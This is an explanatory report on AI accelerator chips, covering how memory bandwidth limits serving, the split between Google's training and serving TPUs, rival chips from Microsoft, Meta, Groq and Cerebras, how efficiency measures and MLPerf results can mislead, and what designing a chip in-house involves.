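A batch of 49 requests produces more than 30 times as many tokens as a single request in the same time, but each user's answer arrives about a third more slowly. That batch fills the memory while the chip runs at only about a tenth of its peak. At 131,072 tokens per request, a second request doesn't fit.

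More chips would hold a bigger batch, but the cache would still limit efficiency. In a very large batch, each request's share of reading the weights is negligible. Each token then takes about 151 billion operations, including attention, and 1.34 GB of cache reads, or 112 operations per byte. That is just over a third of the ratio Ironwood needs to reach its peak speed. With a context of 131,072 tokens, the ratio falls to 11.

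Operators choosing a batch size must therefore trade response speed against cost. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of a talk by Google's engineers, notes that serving costs rise quickly as operators demand shorter delays.

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative sets of weights, called experts. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion per token. This reduces the arithmetic, but all the weights must stay in memory. Tokens in a batch also go to different experts, so each weight the chip loads is used for fewer tokens. When the experts are on different chips, any chip may need to send data to any other.

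### What training needs

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, because the chips must calculate corrections to the weights as well as outputs. Using this rule, Patel and Singh estimate that training Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At peak speed, one Ironwood chip would need 87 years to do this, and a full pod three and a half days. Developers train on thousands of examples at a time, so the chips reuse each weight enough to keep their arithmetic units busy.

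The difficulty in training is keeping thousands of chips synchronized as they exchange corrections to the model. Serving requires less coordination because separate groups of chips can answer separate users. Dighe and Levin (2026) describe Microsoft's serving chip in *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* and argue that a network sized for training would be an unnecessary expense.

Chip failures also disrupt training more than serving. If a chip fails during training, the operator replaces it, reloads the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work done since. A failure in serving interrupts only the requests on the affected chips. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google is aiming for a goodput above 97% with its newest training chip. Goodput is the share of time spent making useful progress, so at 97%, a 100-day run would still lose three days.

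Training also usually needs more precise numbers than serving does. *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (Sharma, 2025) lists 16-bit formats as typically necessary for training, and eight or four bits as often enough for serving. Google's newest training chip can also calculate in four bits, but its engineers acknowledge that this doesn't suit every part of training.

### Google's eighth generation

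Google sold its Ironwood chip for both training and serving. In April 2026 it announced separate chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for serving. Its engineers showed both at the Hot Chips conference later that year. The serving chip is larger and has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while the training chip has six.

The figures below come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) and, for Microsoft's chip, from Dighe and Levin. The last row is peak speed divided by bandwidth.

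| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | Maia 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Training | Serving | Serving |
| Peak 4-bit speed (PFLOP/s, thousands of TFLOP/s) | 12.6 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 288 | 216 |
| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 6,528 | 8,601 | 7,000 |
| On-chip memory (MB) | 128 | 384 | 272 |
| Chips in one pod or cluster | 9,600 | 1,152 | 6,144 |
| 4-bit operations per byte needed to reach peak | 1,930 | 1,174 | 1,443 |

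The 8t has about a tenth less memory bandwidth than Ironwood. Its 4-bit mode runs twice as fast as its 8-bit mode, which implies an 8-bit speed of about 6.3 PFLOP/s, compared with 4.6 for Ironwood. At eight bits, an 8t pod has about 1.4 times the computing performance of an Ironwood pod. Google advertises nearly three times, but that figure compares the 8t's 4-bit performance with Ironwood's 8-bit performance.

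The 8i needs about 40% fewer operations per byte than the 8t to reach its peak, and its network is different too. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, a message may need 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Google's new layout, Boardfly, joins four chips on a board and eight boards in a group, then links up to 36 groups through optical switches. This cuts the longest route among 1,024 active chips to seven hops. The torus suits training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. Shorter routes help when serving a mixture-of-experts model, because a token's next expert may be anywhere in the pod. The 8i also replaces Ironwood's four SparseCores with a circuit that combines results from different cores, a step that each new token requires.

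Vahdat writes that the 8i's larger on-chip memory can hold a model's "active working set". This requires spreading the work over many chips. With Llama 3 70B, one chip's 384 MB would hold the keys and values of only about 1,200 tokens, even if it stored nothing else. A pod of 1,024 active chips could hold those of about 1.2 million tokens, shared among all its users.

In November 2026 Google announced two more versions, including the 8i Max, which puts two 8i chips in one package. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) explains that it is for models with a very long context window, the amount of text or other data a model can consider at once. Google's Gemini accepts a million tokens, roughly 750,000 words. The 8i Max has twice the arithmetic capacity and bandwidth of the 8i, so the balance between them is unchanged, but twice as much computing power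 fits in a rack.

The 8tx is for companies and governments that want to run models on sensitive data. Computers normally decrypt data to process it, and the 8tx isolates the data and the model's weights in a protected area of the hardware during processing. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that the 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t, with different host processors and the Boardfly network. Google is therefore selling its training silicon for serving as well. In November, Google listed all four versions as "coming soon".

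### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's Maia 200 depends heavily on short number formats for its speed. Its 4-bit speed is twice its 8-bit speed and eight times its BF16 speed, so a developer training in BF16 would get much less from it than the 4-bit figure suggests. Its implied BF16 speed is about 1.3 PFLOP/s, little more than half of Ironwood's, although the Maia is slightly faster at 8 bits. Direct links within groups of four chips carry the heaviest traffic, and ordinary Ethernet switches connect the groups.

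Meta began with recommendation systems, which choose posts and advertisements. Its MTIA 200 used ordinary memory with a bandwidth of about 0.2 terabytes per second, which would be very slow for a large language model. The next four chips use HBM. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) gives the increases in bandwidth from one chip to the next. Wccftech's *Meta ‘Sprays Out’ Four MTIA AI Chips in Two Years* gives the MTIA 300's bandwidth and the power of all four, which together yield these figures:

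| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Training recommendation systems | General | Serving generative AI | Serving generative AI |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 6.1 | about 9 | about 18 | about 28 |
| Power (watts) | 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,700 |

Meta shifted its priority from computing speed to memory bandwidth partway through the series. Between the 300 and the 400, 8-bit speed rose by 400% and bandwidth by only 51%. Between the 400 and the 450, Meta doubled the bandwidth and raised 4-bit speed by 75%. By the earlier calculation, the MTIA 500's memory is fast enough for a 70-billion-weight model to generate almost 200 tokens per second for one user, nearly four times Ironwood's limit. Meta plans to deploy the 450 and 500 in 2027, so the numbers for those two chips are design figures.

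### Keeping the whole model on the chip

Groq and Cerebras, which make merchant chips, keep the weights in on-chip memory instead of HBM. Sharma puts the bandwidth of Groq's chip at 80 terabytes per second and its 16-bit speed at 188 TFLOP/s. The chip needs only about 2.4 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, compared with 316 for Ironwood, so it can decode small batches efficiently.

This speed requires a lot of hardware, because on-chip memory takes up much more silicon per byte than off-chip memory. The 576 Groq chips that serve a 70-billion-weight model draw 215 watts each, or about 124 kilowatts in total. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second. Holding 140 GB of weights would take four of its systems, each drawing 23 kilowatts, not counting any cache. Such systems make the most sense where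 users will pay for very fast answers.

### Two chips or one?

Google's engineers argue that circuits a workload doesn't use still take up chip area and part of the power budget. A network that spans 9,600 chips is of little use for serving, and extra HBM isn't worth adding to a chip whose arithmetic units are already busy. Meta similarly says that manufacturers design GPUs for large-scale training and then sell them for serving, where they are often less cost-effective.

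The published gains don't show how much came from using separate chips for training and serving. Google reports that the 8t delivers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's performance per dollar for training, and that the 8i delivers up to 80% more than Ironwood for serving. But both chips are also a generation newer, with faster arithmetic in short number formats. A fair comparison would be with a single eighth-generation chip designed for both jobs, which Google didn't build. Microsoft's claim of 30% better performance per dollar likewise compares the Maia 200 with the newest hardware the company already had.

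A flexible chip protects its owner against bad forecasts because the owner can move it between training and serving. A company with separate chips that misjudges the balance may end up with idle training chips and too few for serving, or the reverse. Vahdat says Google anticipated the growth in serving several years before its separate training and serving chips were ready. Amazon still uses one Trainium line for both, with Trainium3SR as a variant for serving.

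Within serving, prefill needs arithmetic while decode needs bandwidth, so some operators run the two phases on separate groups of chips, which Meta's software supports. Sharma found that accelerators differed by up to 3.7 times depending on batch size and input length, and that no design was best at everything.

Separate chips for training and serving make the most sense for a company with enough steady work to keep both kinds busy. Google can reduce the risk of specializing because its two chips share software and both can train and serve. For a smaller buyer, or one whose models change quickly, a flexible chip that can do both jobs is safer.

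### Rules written for training runs

Reinforcement learning makes it unreliable to watch only training chips when enforcing a rule like the revoked American order of 2023, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. In this form of training, a model makes many attempts at a task. A program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Producing the attempts is decode, so it suits a serving chip. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the 8i as "optimized for inference and reinforcement learning" and recommends the 8tx for small-scale training as well as confidential serving.

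The number of operations is also a poor measure of how much hardware reinforcement learning occupies. A chip decoding at a tenth of its peak speed performs a tenth as many operations each day as one running at full speed, so a developer could devote a large fleet to reinforcement learning while the count rose slowly. A rule based on the count would also have to specify whether the model's attempts count as training.

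The two Google chips would reach the order's cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second at similar cluster sizes: about 7,900 chips for the TPU 8t and 9,900 for the TPU 8i, counting 4-bit operations. A limit on each chip's arithmetic speed would be more misleading, because it could exempt hardware that is very good at serving. Groq's chip, for example, has a twelfth of Ironwood's 16-bit speed but 11 times its bandwidth. A government concerned with how many copies of a powerful model someone can run would also need to measure memory capacity and bandwidth.

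The network connecting the chips may be a better sign of a large training run than the chip's name. Few serving jobs need 9,600 chips working in step, but the first and largest stage of training a leading model does. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise from the hardware, because separate groups of chips can produce the attempts the model learns from, and those same groups can serve customers the next day.

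## How is an accelerator's efficiency measured?

An accelerator's efficiency is the amount of useful work it does per unit of time, electricity, money or carbon emissions. Companies quote at least seven measures, and a chip can do well on one and poorly on another. The table starts with a measure that anyone can calculate from a chip's design and ends with measures that depend on how and where the owner runs the chip.

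| Measure | Calculation | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | operations per cycle × cycles per second | Comparing chips on paper |
| Utilisation | useful FLOP/s ÷ peak FLOP/s | Finding wasted capacity |
| Goodput | actual progress ÷ progress without failures | Judging long training runs |
| Performance per watt | FLOP/s or tokens per second ÷ watts | Planning a site with limited power |
| Performance per TCO | performance ÷ total cost of ownership | Choosing what to buy |
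| Cost per token | cost per hour ÷ tokens per hour | Pricing a service |
| Carbon per operation | lifetime emissions ÷ lifetime operations | Estimating climate impact |

### Peak speed and utilisation

Peak speed is easy to check because it can be calculated from the chip's design, without access to the machine. That makes it convenient for regulators, and American export rules score chips partly by peak speed. But real programs run slower than the peak, often much slower.

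Utilisation is the share of the peak that a real workload uses. A developer can calculate it for a training run from the size of the model and the length of the run, using the rule of six operations per weight for each token:

```
utilisation = (6 × weights × tokens) ÷ (chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip)
```

An Ironwood pod would need more than eight days to train Llama 3 70B at 40% utilisation, compared with three and a half days at peak speed.

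The top line of the formula counts only the operations the model needs, because counting repeated work would inflate utilisation. *NeuronMLP* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that multiplied three matrices on Amazon's first-generation Trainium, which has two cores, each with a peak of 95 TFLOP/s. The straightforward method took 1.57 milliseconds for 85.9 billion operations, or 55 TFLOP/s, which is 58% utilisation if the test ran on one core. Another method avoided writing an intermediate result to high-bandwidth memory by recalculating it whenever the chip needed it. This took 18.06 milliseconds and 343.6 billion operations, three quarters of which were repeats. Again assuming one core, utilisation was 20% if all the operations are counted, but 5% if only the necessary ones are.

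A chip can have high utilisation just because its peak speed is low. Memory bandwidth usually limits decode, so a chip with half the peak speed and the same memory would produce text just as fast, at twice the utilisation.

### Goodput

Goodput accounts for the time a training run loses to failures. Jouppi and colleagues report a goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on several TPU v5p pods. A similar measure for Gemini 1.0, which Google trained on TPU v4 at a smaller scale, was 97%. A run with more chips and sites has more ways to fail, so the difference doesn't show that TPU v5p is less reliable.

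Utilisation and goodput multiply, so a pod at 40% utilisation and 93% goodput does useful work at 37% of its peak speed. At that rate, the Llama run takes just over nine days.

Goodput compares a system only with its own normal speed, so a slow cluster that never failed would score 100%. Goodput can also include work that a faulty chip has corrupted without anyone noticing.

### Performance per watt and per dollar

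A watt is one joule of energy per second, so a chip's performance per watt is also the number of operations it performs per joule. A faster chip isn't necessarily better on this measure. In its statement for MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026), the British benchmarking company KRAI reported running the same training job on two Nvidia chips, the GH200 and the H200. The GH200 took 30–35% longer but drew about 510 watts, compared with about 700 for the H200. Energy is power multiplied by time, so the GH200 used 2–5% less energy for the job.

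Total cost of ownership (TCO) adds the costs of power, cooling, buildings and operation to the purchase price. Performance per TCO was long the natural measure for a company buying thousands of machines. In 2024, Amin Vahdat, Xiaoyu Ma and David Patterson of Google urged designers to also consider how much power a system draws on average for the useful work it does. Patterson and three other engineers write in their description of Ironwood that the industry now values performance per watt more than performance per TCO, because companies struggle to get enough electricity for new data centres.

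A shortage of power can change which system is the better choice. In an invented example, a company has a site with 100 megawatts and can't get more. System A performs 2 TFLOP/s per watt and costs $30 per watt over its life, while system B performs 1.5 TFLOP/s per watt and costs $20 per watt.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the full site (million TFLOP/s) | 200 | 150 |
| Lifetime cost of the full site | $3 billion | $2 billion |
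| Speed per dollar (TFLOP/s) | 0.067 | 0.075 |

B is better value, but A gets a third more computing out of the site. If the company has more customers than it can serve, the extra output may be worth the extra billion dollars. If it could get another 33 megawatts elsewhere, it could match A's output with B for about $2.7 billion. Google's ranking therefore makes more sense for a company that is short of electricity than for one that is short of money.

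Performance per watt is also easier for outsiders to check than total cost of ownership (TCO). Manufacturers often publish a chip's rated power, which engineers use to work out how much heat the cooling system must remove, but hardly any company publishes its TCO.

### How a 3,600-fold gain shrinks

Google's 3,600-fold gain in pod speed from TPU v2 to Ironwood compares 16-bit operations on TPU v2 with 8-bit operations on Ironwood. When both pods use BF16, a 16-bit format, the gain is about 1,800-fold. Jouppi and colleagues also report a 29-fold gain in speed per watt, but it mixes 8-bit and 16-bit operations in the same way, so it halves too when both pods use BF16.

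| Ironwood pod ÷ TPU v2 pod | Google's comparison | BF16 on both |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| Rated power | 123 | 123 |
| Peak speed per rated watt | 29 | 15 |

Google's version is defensible because TPU v2 had no 8-bit circuits, so a developer whose model trains well in FP8 gets the whole gain by moving to Ironwood. A developer who needs 16 bits gets only half as much. The chipmaker AMD makes a similar comparison in MLCommons' collection, reporting that its chips became 3.5 times as fast at one training task between two rounds of tests. Between those rounds, AMD changed the chip and also switched from an eight-bit number format to a four-bit one. Its comparison is more informative because the model had to reach a set level of quality in both rounds.

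Google's figures also rest on peak speed and rated power. Vahdat, Ma and Patterson had recommended measuring both on real workloads, and Jouppi and colleagues acknowledge that their own chart doesn't do this. Their carbon emissions data allow a rough check, because those depend on measured performance per watt. From TPU v5p to Ironwood, peak speed per rated watt rose 5.6-fold by Google's method and 2.8-fold in BF16, while emissions from electricity fell by a factor of 3.7 per operation. If the electricity was equally clean, the real efficiency gain was about two thirds of the advertised 5.6-fold, which is still large for a single generation.

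The previous step, from TPU v4 pods to TPU v5p pods, raised peak speed per watt by only 6%. A v5p pod has 3.5 times the peak speed of a v4 pod, but its rated power is 3.4 times as high.

These ratios matter to a regulator who estimates a site's computing capacity from its electricity supply. In BF16, a megawatt of Ironwood chips has about 15 times the peak speed of a megawatt of TPU v2 chips, so the size of the power connection is of limited use unless the regulator also knows which generation of chips it feeds.

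### Cost per token

Companies that serve models usually care most about what each token costs them:

```
cost per million tokens = cost per hour ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000
```

Suppose an Ironwood chip costs its user $5 an hour, an invented price. Under the limits calculated earlier for Llama 3 70B, it could produce at most 52 tokens per second for a single user, at $26.70 per million tokens. Serving 49 users at once, it could produce up to 1,740 per second, at $0.80 per million. The cost per token differs by a factor of 33 on the same chip with the same model. A cost per token means little without the number of users, the length of their prompts and the speed at which each receives an answer.

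Software also affects the result. NVIDIA reports that, in one test, its GB300 system produced up to 2.7 times as many tokens per second as it had six months earlier, using the same hardware and power. This reduced the cost per token by more than 60%. Few differences between rival chips are that large, so a comparison between a well-tuned system and a newly supported one may mostly reflect differences in software.

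Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that in November 2026 Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, delivered more than ten times the GB300's tokens per watt when serving Kimi K3, a large open model. The Vera Rubin figures are provisional. Details of both runs follow.

| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 | 32 |
| Simultaneous requests | 48 | 1,024 |
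| Tokens per second | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 60 | 100.9 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 56 | 50 |

The ratio is 11, as Nvidia says, and each user gets text at about the same speed on both systems. But the GB300 was handling one request per chip while Vera Rubin was handling 32, and small batches are inefficient on any chip of this kind. The GB300 may have been unable to serve more people at that speed, or Nvidia's engineers may have spent less time tuning it. We can't tell which from the figures alone. One in ten Vera Rubin users also waited more than 4.7 seconds for an answer to begin, compared with 2.3 seconds on the GB300.

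### Carbon per operation

Performance per watt doesn't include the emissions from making a chip. Jouppi and colleagues recommend a measure that does, which Google calls compute carbon intensity. It divides a chip's emissions by the operations it actually performs, and has two parts:

```
carbon per operation             = carbon from electricity + carbon from manufacture
                                   (each per operation)

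carbon from electricity          = emissions per unit of electricity
                                   ÷ measured performance per watt
```

Google spreads the emissions from manufacture, including those from extracting raw materials, over a life of six years. For TPU v5p, the total is 265 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per 10¹⁸ operations. Electricity accounts for about three quarters of it. Jouppi and colleagues use this figure to estimate the emissions from training GPT-3, which took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, if the training had run on TPU v5p:

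```
3.14 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁸   = 314,000
314,000 × 265 grams  = 83 million grams
                     = 83 tonnes
```

Their paper gives the result as "83 million metric tons", but the correct figure is 83 metric tons, because a metric ton is a million grams. Patel and Singh cite an estimate of 552 metric tons for the real training run, which used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. The misprinted figure is about 150,000 times that estimate.

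The correct figure is still less than a sixth of the 552 tonnes. Part of the gap exists because TPU v5p is newer than the chips that trained GPT-3, and part comes from accounting. In its figure of 265 grams, Google takes credit for the carbon-free energy it buys. Based on the emissions of the local grids that supply Google's data centres, electricity alone accounts for 712 grams per 10¹⁸ operations, and the estimate for GPT-3 rises to 224 tonnes, excluding emissions from manufacturing. On Ironwood, it would be 61 tonnes. Two companies' carbon figures are comparable only if both use the same method.

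Carbon per operation also counts all operations equally, regardless of their precision. Switching from 16 bits to eight may therefore improve the figure even though the model needs just as many operations. An algorithm that needs half as many operations will reduce emissions, but it won't improve carbon per operation.

### MLPerf

The best-known attempt to compare AI hardware on equal terms is MLPerf, a set of tests that began in 2018. MLCommons, a consortium of more than 125 members and affiliates, runs it. Chipmakers, server manufacturers and cloud companies test their own systems and submit the results for review. In the training tests, each system is scored on how long it takes to train a given model to a set quality. The quality target prevents a company from gaining speed by using a number format too imprecise to reach that quality.

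In MLPerf's closed division, all participants must use the same model and largely the same training method. The open division allows changes, which can affect training time more than the hardware does. HPE, a server manufacturer, took 475 minutes to train a 405-billion-weight Llama model to the benchmark's target on one rack of Nvidia chips. It cut the time to 158 minutes by shortening the warm-up, the opening stage in which training makes smaller corrections, and then to 50 minutes by also processing fewer examples at each step.

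MLPerf times need careful reading even in the closed division. In November 2026, Vera Rubin trained the 671-billion-weight model DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 4.14 minutes, and the GB300 took 8.03. Rojas (2026), in *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks*, notes that both used 1,024 chips, which makes this a fair comparison of two Nvidia generations. But 1,024 chips running for 4.14 minutes is only about 71 chip-hours, a tiny fraction of what training such a model from scratch takes. The test is too short to show how failures would affect a run lasting several weeks.

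A record-setting run can also be inefficient. The cloud company CoreWeave trained the same model in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300 chips and in 2.02 minutes on 8,192. Four times as many chips were 2.7 times as fast, so the larger cluster used 46% more chip time to do the same job. CoreWeave described this as near-linear scaling, meaning that speed rises almost in proportion to the number of chips. Nvidia lost only about 3% in efficiency between 256 and 1,024 Vera Rubin chips. Larger clusters lose more because their chips have more data to exchange for each share of the work.

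MLPerf has given few direct comparisons between Nvidia's chips and custom accelerators, because companies choose what to submit:

- Google entered a TPU, Trillium, in the serving tests of April 2025, but none in September 2025, and it did not enter Ironwood in April 2026, according to taekim, in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*.
- In the training tests of June 2026, Google's statement describes results on groups of chips joined by NVLink, which is Nvidia's network.
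- In the training tests of November 2026, Google (2026) published ten results, some on Ironwood and some on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems.
- Amazon does not appear among the 24 participants in the June training tests, which MLCommons' *CORRECTION* (2026) lists, or among the 27 in the serving tests of September 2025 that insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) covers.
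- Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, entered a cluster of 10,240 chips in November, but they were Nvidia's GB200s, not its own Maia.

The November round is therefore the most useful one for judging the TPU in training. Schilling (2026) concludes in *MLPerf Training v6.1* that Google kept pace, but Google's results came from both kinds of hardware, so this is weaker evidence about Ironwood than it first appears.

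Comparisons are difficult even between companies that regularly take part in MLPerf. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* points out that in the April 2026 serving tests, Nvidia entered systems of up to 288 chips, while AMD compared itself with Nvidia on eight-chip machines. By September AMD had the highest total speed on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that AMD used 512 chips, while Nvidia's GB300 and GB200 entries used 288. A company can get the highest total speed by using more chips, so speed per chip or per watt is more useful to a buyer.

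Even so, MLPerf's results are more trustworthy than a manufacturer's own advertising, because other companies review them and they can be reproduced to some extent. AMD says its partners' times on two Llama tests came within 6% of its own. However, the scores tend to reflect each chip's performance after expert tuning, which an ordinary customer may not achieve.

### Outside tests of Ironwood

In September 2026, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that runs a continuing series of tests called InferenceX, published the first outside results for Ironwood in serving. Its *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) compares Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300. All three chips served Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, using 8-bit numbers. Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar.

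This is the strongest public evidence that a custom accelerator can beat Nvidia's chips on cost, since neither manufacturer published it and all the chips ran the same model in the same format. However, "up to" refers to the most favourable case, and the test used single questions and answers. A follow-up, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026), reports that many TPU customers instead wanted results for agents, which take many steps and build up a long context. Agents put more pressure on memory, so the single-question result may not hold for them.

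Nvidia's B200 and B300 can also calculate in four bits, while Ironwood's shortest floating-point format is eight bits. Using FP8 throughout is a fair test of the same task, but it understates what the Nvidia chips can do for a customer whose model works well in four bits.

SemiAnalysis also compared Ironwood with Nvidia's GB300 rack, under the heading "Apples to Bananas". The Nvidia system ran prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, while the Ironwood TPUs ran both phases together. Any performance gap between them would therefore reflect both the chips and the serving method.

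By November, the chips in these tests were no longer the newest. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) counts four new TPU systems announced in a single year, and Nvidia had begun submitting results for Vera Rubin. Outside testing takes months, so the results usually cover the generation before the one a large customer is about to order.

### Amazon's claims for Trainium

Amazon advertises 30–40% better price-performance for Trainium than for the GPU servers it rents out, which means the same work costs 23–29% less. Song and colleagues overstate this advantage by repeating the claim as 30–40% lower cost at comparable performance.

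They also describe Trainium as comparable to Nvidia's A100 at roughly 60% of the cost. The first-generation chip's two cores have a combined peak of 190 TFLOP/s in BF16, which is 61% of Nvidia's 312 TFLOP/s rating for the A100. The two chips therefore offer about the same peak speed for the money. Trainium could still be better value if real programs used a larger share of its peak speed than of the A100's, but that would need a direct test.

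Song and colleagues compared two ways of programming the same Trainium chip, on six language models and nine datasets, but did not compare the chip with GPUs. Their method made one group of matrix multiplications 1.35 times as fast on average, but produced whole answers only 1.21 times as fast, because the rest of the program didn't speed up. The difference suggests that those multiplications originally took about two thirds of the running time. The study is good evidence that Amazon's own software left some of the chip's speed unused, so a comparison with GPUs would depend partly on who wrote the code.

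### The maker's cost and the renter's price

A dollar figure also depends on who is paying. When Google uses a TPU itself, it pays for manufacture, electricity and a share of the design costs. When it rents one out, the customer pays a price that normally includes Google's profit. A cloud company that buys GPUs pays Nvidia's profit and then adds its own. Suppose, with invented prices, that a TPU and a GPU are equally fast:

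| Cost per hour | TPU | GPU | Saving with the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the company that owns it | $1.00 | $1.60 | 38% |
| To a customer who rents it | $2.00 | $2.40 | 17% |

Both savings are correct, but a customer would save less than 38%. The owner usually keeps its figure secret, while the rental price is a business decision that can change at any time. Amazon sets the prices of both its Trainium and GPU servers. If it cut the rent for Trainium by 10%, Trainium's price-performance would improve by about 11% without any change to the chip. A low price may mean that Trainium is cheap to make and run, or that Amazon is accepting less profit to attract users.

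For several custom accelerators, outsiders can't make even this limited comparison. Meta runs MTIA in its own data centres and OpenAI is keeping Jalapeño for internal use, so an independent laboratory can't ordinarily rent either chip. Their owners can compare them with GPUs on real workloads and at real costs, but have little reason to publish an unfavourable result. TPUs and Trainium are easier to judge because customers can rent them, run their own models and compare the bills.

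## What does it take to design one in-house?

Google takes two to three years to design, manufacture and install a new accelerator, so its engineers must predict that far ahead what the company's models will need. A wrong prediction or a simple mistake takes longer and costs more to correct at each successive stage.

### From workload to working chip

The designers first choose the models that the chip has to run well and measure where those models spend their time. They use these measurements to choose the architecture, including the number of multipliers and the amount of memory. They test each choice in a simulator, a program that predicts how fast the planned chip would run a given model. In the simulator, they can double the size of a memory by changing a number. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that OpenAI's simulator predicts speeds within 5% of those measured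 on the real chip.

Next, engineers describe what every circuit does in each clock cycle, using a language that looks much like programming code. A synthesis tool translates this description into logic gates, the small circuits that combine ones and zeros. SemiAnalysis dates the first commercial synthesis tool to 1987 and explains that engineers previously placed transistors by hand, on chips that had a few thousand of them, compared with billions today.

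Engineers must then verify the design, which means checking that the logic does what the designers intended. Verification takes about half of a project's time, according to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey with 604 participants. Nobody can test every case. A single cell of a TPU's systolic array multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds the product to a 32-bit running total, so its 64 bits of input have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations. A machine that tried a billion combinations per second would need about 585 years. Engineers instead pick the cases most likely to reveal a fault, prove some properties mathematically, and run the design on emulators, large machines that imitate the chip at a fraction of its speed.

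Meanwhile, layout engineers use software to place the gates on the silicon and route the wires between them. A signal has to arrive within one clock cycle, which lasts 1.4 billionths of a second on TPU v2. If a wire is too long for that, the engineers move the circuits closer together or spread the operation over two cycles. Adding a cycle changes the logic, so the verification team has to check it again.

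After tape-out, the foundry makes a set of masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of the chip. According to TechNode (2025), a typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars, and the finished chip takes about six months to arrive unless the customer pays for faster manufacturing.

Engineers then switch on the first samples and compare their behavior with the simulations, a stage called bring-up. Before installing thousands of chips, they have to qualify the design for production by running many samples for long periods at different temperatures and voltages. Boards, racks and software must be ready too.

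### Why a late error costs so much

An engineer who finds an error in simulation can correct the code and run the tests again. After tape-out, the same error is much harder to find, because engineers can't directly observe most of the signals inside a chip. Shan and colleagues mention that the first version of OpenAI's chip could record only limited information about its own operation, and that the second version was substantially better at this. After correcting the fault, the engineers must pay for new masks and wait for the foundry again.

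Some errors are cheaper to correct. Designers scatter spare gates across a chip so they can fix a small fault by changing only the wiring, which requires fewer new masks. Programmers can sometimes avoid using a faulty feature. Neither method can fix an architectural mistake, such as too little memory bandwidth.

Most chips need more than one manufacturing run. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) from Siemens reports that 5% of respondents working on chips of this general kind achieved first-silicon success, meaning the first version was good enough for production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives 24% for the survey before 2024's and a historical level of about 30%. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline is especially steep at companies, including hyperscalers,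 that once bought chips and now design their own.

Siemens sells verification software, so it benefits when companies worry about these numbers. The mix of projects has also changed, with more respondents now working on processors and AI accelerators, which are harder to verify than simpler chips, according to Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*. A second run doesn't always mean the first chip was useless, since a company can develop software on it while the foundry makes an improved version. Still, projects rarely finish with only one tape-out, so a company can't count on it.

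### What design partners supply

Even Google gets outside help with the later stages. A design partner's most specialised contribution is the circuits that carry data between chips, called SerDes (short for serialiser/deserialiser). They combine many slow signals inside the chip into a few very fast ones and separate them again at the other end. At these speeds, slight electrical noise can corrupt the data, and engineers have to redesign the circuits for every new manufacturing process. A company with one chip would pay the full cost of that work, which a design partner like Broadcom can spread over many customers.

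OpenAI's Jalapeño has 32 of these fast lanes on a small separate die. Shan and colleagues say that 24 connect it to other chips in the same rack and eight to a wider network of 2,048 chips. Tom's Hardware explains that by using Broadcom's existing Ethernet and chiplet designs, OpenAI can get its own hardware without building a silicon team from scratch. (A chiplet is a small die that shares a package with others.)

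A partner also does much of the physical layout and designs the package. It can order manufacturing, memory and packaging as a large, established customer, which helps a newcomer that has no history with TSMC.

Broadcom and Marvell hold about 95% of this market, by the estimate cited earlier. Broadcom works on chips for Google and OpenAI, which are direct competitors, and reportedly for Anthropic. A regulator could learn a lot from these two firms about which companies were planning large accelerators, a year or more before the chips reached a data centre.

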